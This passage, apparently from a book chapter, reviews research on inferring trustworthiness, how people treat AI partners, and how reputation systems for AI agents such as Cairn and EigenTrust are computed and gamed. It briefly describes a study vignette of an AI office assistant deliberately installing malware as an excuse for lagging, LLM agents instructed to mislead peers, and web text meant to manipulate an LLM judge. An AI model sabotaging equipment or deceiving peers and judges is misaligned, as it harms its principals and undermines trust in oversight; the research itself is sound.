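People also judge character from moral opinions. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, told participants about a runaway trolley that would kill five workers unless a man called Adam pushed a large stranger off a footbridge to stop it. They then showed participants other people's opinions on what Adam should do. One person said that killing was simply wrong, a typical judgement in deontological ethics, which holds that some acts are wrong whatever their results. Another said that saving five lives was better than saving one, a consequentialist judgement because it depends only on results.

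In a trust game with hypothetical money, participants sent 63% of their stake to the person who opposed pushing and 40% to the one who favoured it. Everett and colleagues then repeated the test with real money and paired each participant with only one of the two, so that nobody could guess the study was about the comparison. This time participants sent 59% and 40%, respectively.

They also varied the dilemma. In one version, Adam can flip a switch to drop the stranger through a trapdoor instead of pushing him. In another, he can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one worker. In a third, a wounded soldier is stuck in a trap and begs his commander not to leave him for the enemy to torture to death. The commander can't free him but could kill him first.

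| Dilemma | Participants | Sent to the person against killing | Sent to the person in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, hypothetical money | 219 | 63% | 40% |
| Footbridge, real money | 144 | 59% | 40% |
| Trapdoor | 101 | 67% | 56% |
| Side track | 122 | 53% | 59% |
| Wounded soldier | 145 | 51% | 64% |

The preference remained in the trapdoor version, so a dislike of physical violence can't fully explain it. The difference for the side track wasn't statistically significant, and the preference reversed for the soldier. Everett and colleagues conclude that people trust those who respect others' wishes and don't use anyone merely as a means. The stranger on the footbridge is a means, because his body stops the trolley, whereas the worker's death on the side track is a side effect. The results for the soldier were mixed, since participants entrusted more money to the person who would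 kill him but rated the person who wouldn't as more moral.

Agreement alone does not seem to explain whom participants trusted. More than 70% opposed pushing the stranger, but the minority who favoured it showed no consistent preference for someone who shared their view.

FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* records a successful replication by Bostyn and Roets in 2017. But Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) examined how the details of the dilemma affect the result and concluded, in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, that the preference for deontologists isn't universal. A more serious doubt is whether deontologists deserve this trust. In *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, participants playing for real money trusted deontologists more, but deontologists were no more trustworthy than consequentialists.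 According to Capraro, Sippel and colleagues' 2019 correction, the average transfers were 69.2% to deontologists and 57.7% to consequentialists. Saying what Adam should do in the dilemma costs nothing, whereas the helpers in Jordan and colleagues' experiment had given up real money, and they did turn out to be more trustworthy.

### Being fair and seeming fair

Everett and colleagues based their study on partner choice, the idea that people compete to be chosen as partners and miss out on the gains from cooperation if others avoid them. Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber used this idea in 2013 to explain how human morality evolved. *Free to choose* explains that, in their account, people have to try to control a cheating partner if they can't leave, but can find someone better if they have alternatives. People who take too much therefore lose partners, while people who accept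 too little do worse than they could elsewhere, so the competition favours dividing gains in proportion to what each partner contributed.

Suppose two people finish a job worth 90 pounds and one of them did two-thirds of the work. If she gets less than 60, someone else can attract her with a better offer, and the same is true of her partner if he gets less than 30. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* (Debove, Baumard and André, 2017) simulated a population whose members chose partners by how they would divide what they produced together. Dividing it in proportion to each partner's work was the most successful strategy, and a mathematical model and simulations with neural networks gave the same result.

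Baumard, André and Sperber think this competition gave people a real preference for fair outcomes. Someone who only pretends to be fair has to judge each time whether anyone could find out. Suppose cheating gains her £5 and being caught loses her partnerships worth £100. Cheating pays only if the chance of being caught is below 5%, and people are poor at estimating chances that small. Someone who prefers to be fair gives up a few safe gains of £5 but never loses £100 by being caught.

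*The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* objects that people didn't need to evolve a preference for fairness, because they can manage their reputations by calculating, by wanting others to think well of them, and by wanting to think well of themselves. A real preference for fairness would also lead them to make sacrifices that don't help their reputations. If a community considers it honest for a high-born hunter to give a low-born partner a third of the meat, a hunter who insists on giving more loses food without improving his reputation.

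Defenders of the partner-choice account can reply that people lose less by giving an unnecessary gift than by being exposed as frauds, and that observers discount generosity that looks strategic, as they did in Gambetta and Przepiorka's experiment. This reply works well against the idea that people merely calculate, but less well against the idea that they want to be well thought of, because that desire doesn't require calculation either. Someone who has it may behave exactly like a truly fair person until she is certain that nobody will ever find out, and even then her self-respect might keep her honest. The theory also depends on people having a choice of partners. In the hunting example, the low-born hunter has to accept his third if he has nobody else to hunt with.

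Competition for partners doesn't always favour conduct that helps anyone. In the model in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, observers trust people who have made a sacrifice, because those people are also more likely to make the sacrifices needed to honour that trust. None of the model's conditions depends on how much the original act helped others, so a display of loyalty that requires sacrifice but benefits nobody can also win trust.

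### Computer models of the inference

Cognitive scientists have written programs that infer people's motives from their actions. Inverse planning is based on the assumption that people choose whatever best serves their goals, given what they believe. The program calculates what a person would do under each possible set of goals, compares that with what she did, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each set. Molly Crockett, one of the researchers behind the trolley experiments, describes human observers in similar terms in Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*. She says she can't get inside another person's head, but she can infer their utility function, which describes how much they value each outcome.

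Max Kleiman-Weiner's *Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"* (2019) applies this approach to moral learning. It starts from Hume's observation that nobody can see or taste virtue, which makes it puzzling how people learn moral concepts. His models combine Bayesian learning with planning by several agents, and he tests their predictions in large experiments.

*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) describes a player, the Bayesian Reciprocator, that uses inferences about others' character to decide whom to help. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others want and believe. The Bayesian Reciprocator values its own payoff fully, and values each other player's payoff in proportion to the probability it assigns to that player also being a Bayesian Reciprocator. If giving lowers its own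 payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3, it gives when that probability is above one-third, because three times the probability is then greater than 1.

Suppose Bob and Alice play this game, and Bob is a reciprocator. As in the paper, he starts out believing that there is a 50% chance that Alice is a reciprocator, and equal chances that she is selfish or an altruist, who values everyone's payoff as much as her own. Suppose also that players do the opposite of what they intended 5% of the time. The table gives Bob's beliefs after one act by Alice, rounded to the nearest percent.

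| What Bob sees | Reciprocator | Altruist | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice gives | 66% | 33% | 2% |
| Alice refuses | 9% | 5% | 86% |
| Alice gives after Bob refused her | 9% | 86% | 5% |
| Alice refuses after Bob refused her | 66% | 2% | 33% |

If Alice refuses for no apparent reason, Bob concludes that she is probably selfish. But if he has just refused her, he realises that a reciprocator in her position would think badly of him and refuse too, so he doesn't hold her refusal against her. Bob excuses her by working out what she probably believed, whereas under standing and stern judging, a fixed rule excuses justified refusals.

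Bob's treatment of altruists is harder to defend. Once he is 86% sure that Alice is an altruist, he is only 9% sure that she is a reciprocator, so he stops helping her. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call their player a parochial cooperator because it cares only about those it recognises as its own kind. Emil, who helped Ben out of pity, would do no better with Bob than he did under stern judging.

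In simulations with ten players, reciprocators competed with altruists and selfish players in games whose payoffs and options changed every time. When players could meet only once but often saw what others did, reciprocators became the most common type, and cooperation could survive even if more than 20% of actions were slips. Misperceptions did more harm because each player assumes that the others saw what it saw, so one mistaken observation leaves them with different beliefs, much as in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations. Once players misread 7.5% of actions, selfish players took over, even though everyone could watch every encounter.

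These simulations show that inferring motives can sustain cooperation, but not that people reason this way. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues cite earlier models of the same kind that match human judgements in narrower tasks, such as deciding whether one person is helping or hindering another. The player is also limited by the types it considers, because under Bayes' rule a type that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. If Bob has never considered that someone might reciprocate only until the stakes are high enough to make cheating worthwhile, he will mistake such a player for a reciprocator until it cheats him.

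## Do people judge machines in the same way?

Children can judge a robot by a single move it makes. Neto, Pires and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions*, had children aged 8 to 10 play a LEGO brick game with a robot. Each player started with three bricks and could keep them or cooperate by risking them. If both cooperated, each gained two more bricks, but a player who cooperated alone lost all three. Each child first watched the robot play the game with another child, whom the researchers had privately told to cooperate. Of the 58 children who saw the robot cooperate, 81% then cooperated with it, compared with 36% of the 58 who saw it keep its bricks.

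A child stood to lose three bricks or gain two, so by Coleman's formula she should cooperate only if she thinks the robot has more than a 60% chance of cooperating. Most children acted as if one observation was enough to judge whether the robot's chance was above or below 60%. But nobody in the experiment played with a human partner, so it can't show whether children hold a bad record against a robot as firmly as they would against another child. The children also saw the robot's earlier move for themselves, which is easier to believe than gossip.

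Neto and colleagues then simulated a robot that meets a long series of children, each of whom has seen only its previous move and responds at the rates from the experiment. At those rates, a robot that always cooperates earns about 4 bricks a round, and one that never cooperates keeps 3. A robot that has been refusing earns only 1.8 bricks on average from its first cooperative move, so it has to accept a loss before it can do better. Two of the three simple learning programs they tried still learned to cooperate most of the time. The third did so reliably only when the reward for cooperating was larger.

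### Expecting cooperation without returning it

Indirect reciprocity gives an agent a reason to behave well only if people reward a good reputation. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) found that American adults expected machines to cooperate but often didn't repay them for it. In their version of the trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player could then give each of them 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The 403 participants knew whether their partner was a person or an AI, and the AI cooperated as often as people did.

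Among second players, 79% expected a human partner to trust them and 83% expected an AI partner to. When their partner did trust them, 75% shared the points with a human but only 34% with an AI.

Participants also cooperated less with an AI in two games where both players choose at the same time, although they expected about as much cooperation from it as from a person. To test whether they wanted to beat the machine, the researchers added a fourth game, in which betraying a cooperative partner leaves a player ahead of the partner but worse off than cooperating would. In that game, 80% cooperated with an AI and 86% with a human, a difference that could be due to chance. People seem to have exploited the AI only when they benefited from doing so. Ordinary distrust of outsiders doesn't fit the results either, because people usually expect outsiders to cooperate less.

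In the last experiment, with 326 people, a partner could take a risk for the participant's benefit with no prospect of personal gain. When the partner did so, 43% of participants repaid a human and 22% repaid an AI. Participants also felt less guilty about exploiting an AI than about exploiting a human.

Participants may have had a good reason not to feel guilty about exploiting the AI, since it has no use for money. Karpus and colleagues therefore repeated the trust game and told half of the participants that the AI was earning money for an institution. Participants still exploited it. This version is closer to the situation of an AI agent working for a principal, but people are more willing to shortchange an institution than a particular person, and the researchers didn't test what happens when an individual would lose money.

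The effect isn't universal. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) ran two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants.

| Choice | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player trusts | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
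| Second player shares | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Player cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

Japanese second players still shared somewhat less often with an AI than with a human, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Those who exploited an AI rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 among Americans. The Japanese data are from summer 2021, before chatbots were widely used, so attitudes in both countries may have changed since.

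These percentages also affect what a machine would learn from dealing with people. An AI that trusted American second players would average about 24 points, less than the 30 it could get by refusing to trust them. With Japanese players it would average 39. An agent that adjusted its behaviour to earn more points would therefore stop trusting Americans. Karpus and colleagues warn that machines which learn from people could become less cooperative as a result.

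One way around the problem is to hide that the partner is a machine. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues gave players true or false information about whether their partner in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma was a bot. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when players learned they were bots. Disguise is a serious drawback for any reputation system, though, because people can't attach a record to the right party if they don't know who or what they are dealing with.

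A more promising answer is to build agents that cooperate only conditionally. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages before choosing whether to cooperate. Some partners were agents built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind modern chatbots, and the researchers told participants when they were playing with one. People cooperated with agents that acted fairly about as much as with other people. They cooperated less with selfish agents and with agents that almost always cooperated.

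This resembles the donation game, where defectors exploit players who help everyone. In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) simulated people and AI agents dividing money and found something similar. Agents that refused unfair offers made the simulated people fairer. When those people almost always copied whoever earned most, about 58 such agents, alongside 100 people in each role, were enough to make everyone fair. Under the same conditions, agents that only made generous offers had no effect.

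### When one AI misbehaves

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) tested whether people blame other AIs for what one has done. Each participant read about an office assistant that was either a person or an AI. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software onto company equipment to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it followed normal procedure. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to do various wrong things.

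In the first experiment, 720 Americans judged either chatbot assistants or human assistants in general. In the second, 684 judged all AIs and all humans, and the assistant was named Ezal. The table gives the average rating of each group for wrongdoing.

| Group | After normal conduct | After misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| All AIs | 2.51 | 3.61 |
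| All humans | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first experiment, blame spread to both AI and human assistants, with no statistically significant difference between them. In the second, it spread to AIs in general but not to humanity. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as much alike and have too little experience of them to hold settled opinions. Someone who has known hundreds of people has little to learn about humanity from one bad assistant. But the second experiment changed the assistant's name, the size of the group and the number of groups participants rated, so we can't tell which change stopped blame from spreading among humans.

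The "double standard" in the title partly reflects participants' initial views. Their opinion of AIs fell more than their opinion of humans, but it was higher to begin with, and even after reading about the sabotage they thought AIs less likely than humans to do wrong.

These ratings also do not measure trust, since participants never had to decide whether to rely on another AI. Manoli and colleagues cite work by Longoni and others that comes closer, using 13 experiments and more than 3,000 participants. When an AI made a wrong decision in a government welfare programme, people's opinions of other AIs with similar duties fell more than their opinions of other officials did after a human made the same mistake. The evidence supports a stronger spillover between AIs in some settings, but Manoli and colleagues' first experiment shows that people can generalise just as readily about a human occupation.

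Whether it is unfair to judge one AI by another's faults depends on what the two have in common. If two chatbots run on the same model, a fault in one is good evidence of a fault in the other, but it is much weaker evidence about a chatbot that another company trained.

Researchers disagree more about how much people blame the machine itself. In one study that Manoli and colleagues describe, 248 people blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver for the same kind of accident. In another, 513 people blamed an AI less than a person or a company for a harmful decision. In Manoli and colleagues' own first experiment, misconduct raised the human assistant's rating by 2.6 points and the chatbot's by 1.9, although they write in their discussion that the chatbot was judged more harshly. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* mentions research in which people shifted blame from an AI to its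 designers. A machine's bad act can therefore damage its maker's reputation as well as that of other machines.

### Saying one thing and doing another

People say they trust machines less than humans on moral questions. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies of this with 2,604 participants. In the first, 1,008 people in the UK considered dilemmas such as whether to divert poison gas from a room with six patients to a room with one soldier, then read advice from either human or AI advisers. Some advisers gave the utilitarian answer, to sacrifice one person for the greater good, and others said killing is simply wrong.

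Participants rated AI advisers as less trustworthy than human advisers who gave the same advice, were less willing to listen to them on other issues, and were more ready to blame anyone who followed them. They also trusted both human and AI advisers less for giving utilitarian advice, after Myers and Everett controlled for whether participants agreed with it. The preference for people who refuse to sacrifice one person for several therefore seems to extend to machines. Participants who agreed with an AI's advice were also less confident that they would agree again next time than those who agreed with a human's.

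These findings all measure stated trust, which participants reported on a scale from 1 to 7 with nothing at stake. Stated trust can differ from reliance, which is what people do with the advice. Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, also found that people rated human advisers as more trustworthy, yet LLMs changed their minds about everyday dilemmas just as much as human advisers did. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) similarly reports that 6,896 participants in 12 countries trusted human advisers more but still moved their own judgements towards an AI's advice.

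An AI can change someone's mind by giving her a good argument, or she may simply defer to its recommendation. To distinguish these, Landes and colleagues had an LLM make a recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or absurd reasons. Good reasons persuaded people no more than no reasons did, which suggests that many were deferring to the recommendation itself. Absurd reasons may have made the recommendation less persuasive. If so, people were paying some attention to the reasons.

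It also seems that people can like a machine's advice while doubting the machine. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared advice from GPT-4, a 2023 model, with a New York Times ethics columnist's answers to the same readers' dilemmas. The 187 judges, who included scholars and clergy, found the two about equally useful, and 57% preferred the AI's advice when they had to choose. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, one participant wrote "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Others followed the robot's advice but gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die.

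Survey questions about trust are therefore a poor guide to whether people will let an AI make a decision. A community could look cautious in a survey while its members follow the AI's advice anyway.

### After a mistake

According to Myers and Everett's summary, a classic 2015 study of statistical forecasting by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed that people lost confidence in a statistical model faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for the general reluctance to use machines that perform at least as well as people.

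The 2015 result is over a decade old, and the forecasting models it tested couldn't hold a conversation or give reasons. Newer studies don't show a general refusal to rely on machines. The Americans in Karpus and colleagues' trust game trusted an AI as readily as a human when they moved first, and LLMs were as persuasive as human advisers. People still think less of machines than of humans as moral advisers, though. But these newer studies didn't track how confidence changes after a mistake, so they don't overturn the 2015 finding on that point.

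Losing confidence in a machine quickly can be reasonable. A tired clerk who misreads an invoice on Monday may read it correctly on Tuesday, whereas a program with a fixed flaw will fail on the same invoice every time. Bayes' rule shows how much confidence should fall. Suppose the owner of the small firm is 90% sure that her invoice agent is careful and mishandles 2% of batches, with a 10% chance that it is careless and mishandles 20%. The chance that it will handle the next batch properly is then 96%. A careless agent is ten times as likely to make a mistake, so after one bad batch her confidence that the agent is careful falls to 47%, and the chance that it will handle the next batch properly falls to 89%. If her threshold for trusting it is 90%, as in the earlier example, a single mistake is enough to make her stop.

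Good work restores confidence much more slowly, because careless agents also get most batches right. She would need to see 12 good batches in a row to be as confident as before. Two would be enough to bring the agent back over the threshold, but she won't see any if she has stopped using it. She can solve this by lowering the stakes, for example by capping payments so that the agent can rebuild its record on sums she can afford to lose.

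An apology shouldn't help restore the owner's trust if a careless agent would produce the same one. A repair can help a great deal, as long as someone independent reruns the failed batch and similar ones, because the owner then has evidence about the repaired agent instead of the faulty one. An explanation is useful for the same reason if she can use it to decide what to test.

People may not judge an AI agent by its record. Landes and colleagues concluded that their participants decided whether to defer to the LLM one response at a time, without basing the decision on its past performance. If other users do the same, they may forgive an error as soon as the next answer sounds plausible, and give an agent little credit for a long record of good advice.

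### Which inferences carry over

Judging a machine by what it has done in similar cases is sound as long as the machine hasn't changed. The children who avoided a robot that had kept its bricks used the same evidence they would use to judge a classmate.

An apparent sacrifice is much weaker evidence of good character in an AI agent than in a person. An agent that spends hours on a stranger's problem gives up no free time, and if it refunds a customer, its principal pays. Such acts can still reveal what its developers trained it to do or what its principal told it to do. A person who agrees to help without first asking how much effort or money it will take seems committed, but an agent may agree at once because it calculates this quickly or because nobody programmed it to check.

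Warmth and fluency can mislead even more, because developers can train both into a model whatever its other faults. A friendly, articulate message from an AI agent may therefore be little evidence that the agent is trustworthy. A considered explanation usually takes a person some thought and knowledge, but a language model can write one for a payment it never checked, so the explanation is weaker evidence of both when it comes from a model.

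People respond to how an AI treats them. In *Human–AI collaboration*, participants played a decision-making task alongside AI teammates and preferred those that seemed considerate of their intentions and left them something useful to do. A teammate's productivity was a poor predictor of whether they liked it. Their preference was partly sensible, since a teammate that keeps getting in the way is a bad one even if it is productive. But considerate behaviour in a shared task is weak evidence of how an agent would behave with access to somebody's bank account.

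An AI's moral opinions deserve similar caution. The trapdoor experiment showed that, even among people, saying that killing is wrong can win trust without being a sign of trustworthiness. A developer can also make an AI give whichever answer users prefer without changing how it acts.

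## How can an AI agent's reputation be computed?

A reputation system pools many users' reports of what an AI agent has done. It has to identify the agent, observe an interaction, rate it, combine the rating with earlier ones, and report a score with its uncertainty. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm et al., 2026) describes a working system called Cairn. AI agents can look up a website, a tool or another agent in Cairn before using it, and submit a rating afterwards.

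### From an interaction to a rating

Pooling ratings helps only if they concern the same thing. Cairn gives each entity an identifier and ignores superficial differences, such as the sort order in a web address, that would split one service's ratings across many entries. It keeps individual articles in the medical database PubMed separate, because a good rating for one article is no evidence about another. Agents are harder to identify consistently, because someone can change the model behind an identifier or replace an identifier that has a bad reputation with a new one. Older systems often assumed that neither would happen.

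The next step is to observe what the agent does. For users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Cairn's software can monitor each web search and tool call and send it, with an excerpt of the result, to a small language model that judges it. This is cheap enough to do all the time, but the model receives only the excerpt, so it could easily miss a forged invoice.

A rating in Cairn runs from 0 for harmful to 1 for flawless, with written descriptions of the levels in between. The rater gives the rating a weight of 1 after using the entity, or 0.5 after only inspecting it. Raters can add a written explanation and separate scores for aspects such as accuracy, safety and cost. A web page or an agent's message may contain text meant to manipulate the judge, so the judge is instructed to score any such attempt 0.

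*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), which studies negotiations between LLM agents, gives the language model a smaller role in scoring trust. After each episode, the model counts each partner's positive and negative actions and notes the rounds in which they happened. Ordinary code then computes the trust score. This rules out arithmetic mistakes by the model, though it can still misjudge the actions it counts.

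### The Beta model

Cairn and several other systems for AI agents adapt a formula by Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*. An agent with r good ratings and s bad ones gets

score = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

Seven good ratings and one bad one give a score of (7 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.8. Adding the 1 and the 2 has the same effect as starting every newcomer with one good rating and one bad one. A newcomer therefore scores 0.5, and a first good rating raises the score to 0.67 instead of 1.

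The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Before any ratings arrive, the model treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each rating then makes some rates more likely and others less. The resulting probability curve over success rates is called a Beta distribution. The score is the curve's average, and the curve's width shows how uncertain the score is. An agent with 79 good ratings and 19 bad ones also scores 0.8, but its curve is only about a third as wide as that of the agent with seven good ratings and one bad one.

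A delegator can use the score as P in Coleman's formula. The forty good reports on the invoice agent give 41/42, or 0.98, which is above the firm's threshold of 0.9. But the model assumes that the next job is like the earlier ones, which is false when the invoice is forged.

To combine ratings from several people, the system adds up the good ones and the bad ones separately. This works as long as the ratings are independent, so the same experience must not count twice. Jøsang and Ismail also give a formula for discounting a rating according to the rater's own record. A single good rating counts as 0.73 of a rating if the rater has eight good ratings and no bad ones, as 0.29 if the rater has three of each, and as nothing if the rater is new.

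Agents change, so old ratings should matter less. The 2002 model multiplies all earlier ratings by a forgetting factor whenever a new one arrives. With a factor of 0.9, an agent's good ratings can never add up to more than ten, and its score can't exceed 11/12, or about 0.92. With a lower factor, the score reflects a change sooner but is based on less evidence.

### Cairn's version

Cairn forgets by the clock instead, and every rating loses half its influence every three days. Let r and s now stand for the good and bad ratings that remain after this fading, and n for their sum. A full-weight rating of 0.7 adds 0.7 to r and 0.3 to s. Cairn then calculates

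average = (r + 1)/(n + 2)

confidence = n/(n + 3)

score = confidence × average + (1 − confidence) × 0.5.

The 3 in the second line is the shrinkage constant, k. It sets how much evidence is needed to move the score away from 0.5, since confidence reaches one-half when n equals k. If a new agent receives one rating of 0, its average is 1/3 and its confidence is 1/4, so its score is 1/12 + 3/8, or 0.458. A single malicious or flattering rating therefore moves a new agent's score only slightly.

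| Agent's record | Average | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ratings | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One rating of 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.458 |
| One perfect rating | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.542 |
| Twenty perfect ratings, all new | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| The same, three days later | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| The same, six days later | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| The same, twelve days later | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.56 |

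The score alone can mislead a delegator. Twenty perfect ratings give an average of 0.95 but a score of 0.895. The invoice firm, whose threshold is 0.9, would therefore use the agent if it went by the average but refuse if it went by the score. Coleman's formula requires the average. The two starting ratings already pull the average towards 0.5 when there are few ratings, and Cairn's last step pulls it further in that direction. That step limits any one rater's influence, but it also means that the score doesn't estimate the chance of success until an agent has many recent ratings. Cairn reports the confidence along with the score, so a user can calculate the average from them.

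Rapid forgetting also favours busy agents. An agent that receives one perfect rating a day never scores above about 0.72, because its old ratings fade as fast as new ones arrive. An agent with 100 fresh ratings scores about 0.79, even if 20 of them are bad.

*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases that many agents maintain together, instead forgets old ratings by shrinking the good and bad totals in proportion, including the starting ratings. An inactive agent therefore keeps its average, but the system becomes less certain of it. After three days of inactivity, the agent with twenty perfect ratings would still have an average of 0.95. This seems better for an agent that nobody has altered, while Cairn's method suits web services, which can break without anyone announcing it.

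When an agent asks Cairn for recommendations, the system leaves out any entity with a confidence below 0.3. The agent with twenty perfect ratings would drop off the list after about twelve days without new ratings. If a user asks about a particular entity, Cairn always returns its score and confidence, and the user can also read the raters' explanations.

### Weighting the raters

Cairn's formula has no term for the rater's own standing. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed for file-sharing networks, is built around one. Computers in these networks download files from strangers, and some of the strangers send fakes. Each computer subtracts its bad downloads from its good ones for every partner, sets negative results to zero, and scales the rest so that they add up to 1. These are the shares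 of trust it gives to others. A computer's standing is then

(1 − a) × (the sum, over all raters, of rater's standing × share of trust given) + a × (its starting trust).

Only a few computers, such as those of the network's designers, are trusted at the start. Each computer's reputation depends on the reputations of the others, so the program repeats the calculation until the scores barely change. In a simulated network of 1,000 computers, this took fewer than ten rounds.

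Suppose a is 0.2 and two cheats give all their trust to each other. If nobody else trusts them, they lose a fifth of their standing in every round and end with none, whereas if a were 0, they would keep whatever they started with. The starting trust therefore prevents the cheats from keeping their standing through each other's trust alone, but trusting each other still helps them if an outsider trusts one of them. If an honest computer gives one of the cheats a tenth of its trust, that cheat ends up with 22% of the honest computer's standing, compared with 8% if the other cheat had not returned its trust.

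In simulations where 40% of the computers belonged to a malicious group, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Some of the remaining fakes came from honest computers, which were programmed to send a bad file 5% of the time.

EigenTrust assumes that computers that send good files also rate others honestly. Kamvar and colleagues tested what happens when this is false by having some malicious computers send only good files and give all the trust they earned to others that sent only fakes. The group could then spread 5,000 fake files by supplying about 400 good ones. When each malicious computer had to earn its own trust by mixing good files with fakes, spreading the same number of fakes took more than 1,000 good files.

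One remedy is to judge an agent's conduct separately from its honesty as a rater. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for groups of LLM agents that work on a problem together. Each agent keeps one Beta rating of a peer's work and another of the peer's reliability as a rater. It lowers the reliability rating when the peer's reports differ too much from what it already believes. This could also penalise an honest rater, such as the first firm to report a forged invoice after forty good reports.

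The agents took a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When three of the five had instructions to mislead the others, the group answered 83.0% of questions correctly with the reputation system and 33.3% without it. But the system includes a language model that checks each message for errors, and removing the system removed those checks too, so some of the gain may come from catching bad messages as they arrive rather than from tracking who sent them.

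*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of what the records contribute. Ten LLM agents answered the same questions, and different methods combined their answers using the same feedback on earlier tasks. When no agent was malicious, a plain majority vote did at least as well as Beta scores or EigenTrust on three of four measures. With up to three malicious agents, Beta scores were the best of the older methods on competition mathematics, at 54.4% correct, while the paper's own method reached 62.0%. Besides using past feedback, that method examines each current answer before counting it and limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same model, so the comparison doesn't show how much each feature helped. The result does suggest that an agent's current work should be checked even when its record is good.

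### Separate records for separate tasks

A single score can also hide what an agent is good at. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, imagine a client who wants a security audit of a program that controls 10 million dollars. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, according to automated tests. Another has completed only 50 debugging tasks, with an 88% success rate, but has also completed 30 security audits with an 85% success rate, according to human experts. If the client combined all of each agent's results into one Beta score, the debugging specialist would rank higher, with about 0.92 compared to 0.86.

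Chishti and colleagues propose a separate record, or reputation card, for each kind of task. Recent work and rigorously checked work count for more on each card. For the audit, the client would look only at the security cards. The debugging specialist's security card lists ten tasks, but only automated scanners have checked them, so the agent with 30 expert-checked audits ranks higher.

This proposal includes no experiments, and dividing reputation by task leaves fewer ratings for each kind. An agent with 500 ratings spread evenly over 50 kinds of task has only ten for each, and it has no reputation in any kind of task it hasn't done before. The designer also has to decide how finely to divide the tasks. *TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) avoids fixed categories by giving each agent a list of numbers that represents its reputation across topics, so work in one field also adds to its reputation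 in related fields. In a small test with 50 agents, up to 98% of the top five results suited the request when the agents had dealt with one another often, and 78% when they had not.

Separate records would help the invoice firm mainly by showing which tasks the agent has no ratings for. The record for detecting forged invoices would be empty, so the owner would know that nobody had tested the agent on that task.

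### Testing Cairn

Chard and colleagues tested Cairn's scoring in simulations where agents chose partners, gave them tasks and rated the results. Some agents were honest but unreliable. Others always gave wrong answers, rated every peer 0, praised only their own group, or behaved well at first and then badly. The shrinkage constant was 5 instead of 3, so scores changed slightly more slowly. The results are averages over 100 runs.

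When raters were truthful, the scores were accurate. Unreliable agents' final scores differed from their true success rates by an average of 0.017. The system also caught 95% of the agents that turned bad during the simulation, and caught the rest when the researchers extended the simulation. But Cairn reduces the weight of bad ratings as quickly as that of good ones. After an agent was caught, it received little work and its bad ratings lost weight, so other agents began to use it again until the system caught it from their new ratings. With k at 3, an agent with twenty ratings of 0 scores 0.10, but its score rises to 0.44 after twelve days of inactivity.

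Dishonest raters did almost no damage as long as they were a clear minority. As agents that rated everyone 0 approached half of the population, the system began to label nearly all the honest agents untrustworthy. The change was sudden because a modest increase in dishonest raters can push every honest agent's score below a user's cutoff. If 40% of raters give an honest agent 0 and the rest give it 1, its score settles near 0.6, and if 60% give it 0, near 0.4. A user who avoids agents below 0.5 would accept all the honest agents in the first case and reject them all in the second. Groups that praised only their own members also escaped detection once they were no longer a minority. Cairn is vulnerable to this because it counts raters, and raters can be easy to create on today's marketplaces.

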